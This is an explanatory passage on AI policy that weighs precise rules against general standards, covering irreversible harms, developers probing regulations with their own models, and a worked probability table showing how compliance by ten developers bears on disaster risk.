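**AI changes quickly.** Precise rules therefore soon go out of date, which favours general duties and regular review. The speed of change also counts against waiting for the courts, because an AI model could be obsolete long before a lawsuit about it ended. According to *Regulation Works*, British researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and American states reached their main settlement with the cigarette companies in 1998.

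**Some of AI's possible harms may be irreversible.** In the 1950s a long stretch of the Thames had no fish, but they began to return after sewage treatment improved in the 1960s. People could still repair much of the damage after discovering that the old rules were too weak. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake or to be compensated through liability. This favours early regulation and is a serious problem for proposals that rely on trial and error, including those of Paz and Dickinson.

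Bad laws can be hard to reverse too. Dickinson notes that obsolete statutes are difficult to repeal, and a law that gave one government or company lasting control over advanced AI could do permanent damage. The International Center for Law & Economics defends restraint partly because a government that waits can decide later with better information. That argument holds only if the worst harm is unlikely to happen in the meantime.

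**AI developers can use their own products to look for gaps in the rules they must follow.** Carmakers could not do this with emission rules. A developer can also use its newest model before any regulator does. This mostly weakens precise rules that legislators seldom revise. Regulators who use AI to test draft rules may have to rent it from a company they regulate. These problems are an argument for using standards rather than precise rules, and for giving regulators early access to new models.

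### Ten developers and one breach

Suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of complying with a rule, independently of one another. The chance that all ten comply is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one does not.

This would hardly matter for ordinary pollution. If the developers were ten equal factories, on average 5% of the intended cut in pollution, and 5% of its benefit, would be lost. But if a single breach were certain to cause a disaster, the same level of compliance would leave a 40% chance of disaster.

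A breach is not yet a disaster, however. Let d be the chance that a developer who does what the rule forbids causes one. If all ten would do it without the rule, the chance of at least one disaster is:

- without the rule: 1 − (1 − d)^10
- with the rule: 1 − (1 − 0.05d)^10

| Chance that a breach causes a disaster (d) | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Share of risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
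| 1% | 9.6% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 4.9% | 92% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 22% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% | 60% |

When a breach is unlikely to cause a disaster, the rule removes nearly as large a share of the harm as it does with pollution. That share falls as breaches become more dangerous. Even removing 92% of the risk may not be enough, because a 4.9% chance of catastrophe is still very high.

The table overstates the rule's benefit if some developers would have been careful anyway. It also covers only one period. If the 95% applied separately to each year, the chance of five years without a breach would be 0.95^50, or about 8%.

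Compliance is probably not independent across developers either, because they face similar commercial pressure and may find the same loophole. If they always complied or failed together, the chance of no breach would rise to 95%, but the other 5% of the time all ten would break the rule. Developers also differ in how likely they are to comply. If nine complied with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.60, the average would still be about 95%, but the chance that all ten complied would fall to 55%, and most of the risk would come from that one company.

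Supporters of firmer regulation can use this result to argue that ordinary enforcement is too weak. For a 95% chance that all ten comply, each would need about a 99.5% chance of complying. That might require constant inspection, control over chips or fewer developers.

Opponents can answer that no government is likely to achieve this, and that a rule that nine careful developers obey does little about a careless tenth. They might prefer to spend the money on defences that work no matter who causes the harm, such as more secure power grids and faster detection of new diseases. But the same arithmetic applies if there is no rule and ten developers merely promise to be careful. A 95% chance that each keeps its promise is then probably optimistic.
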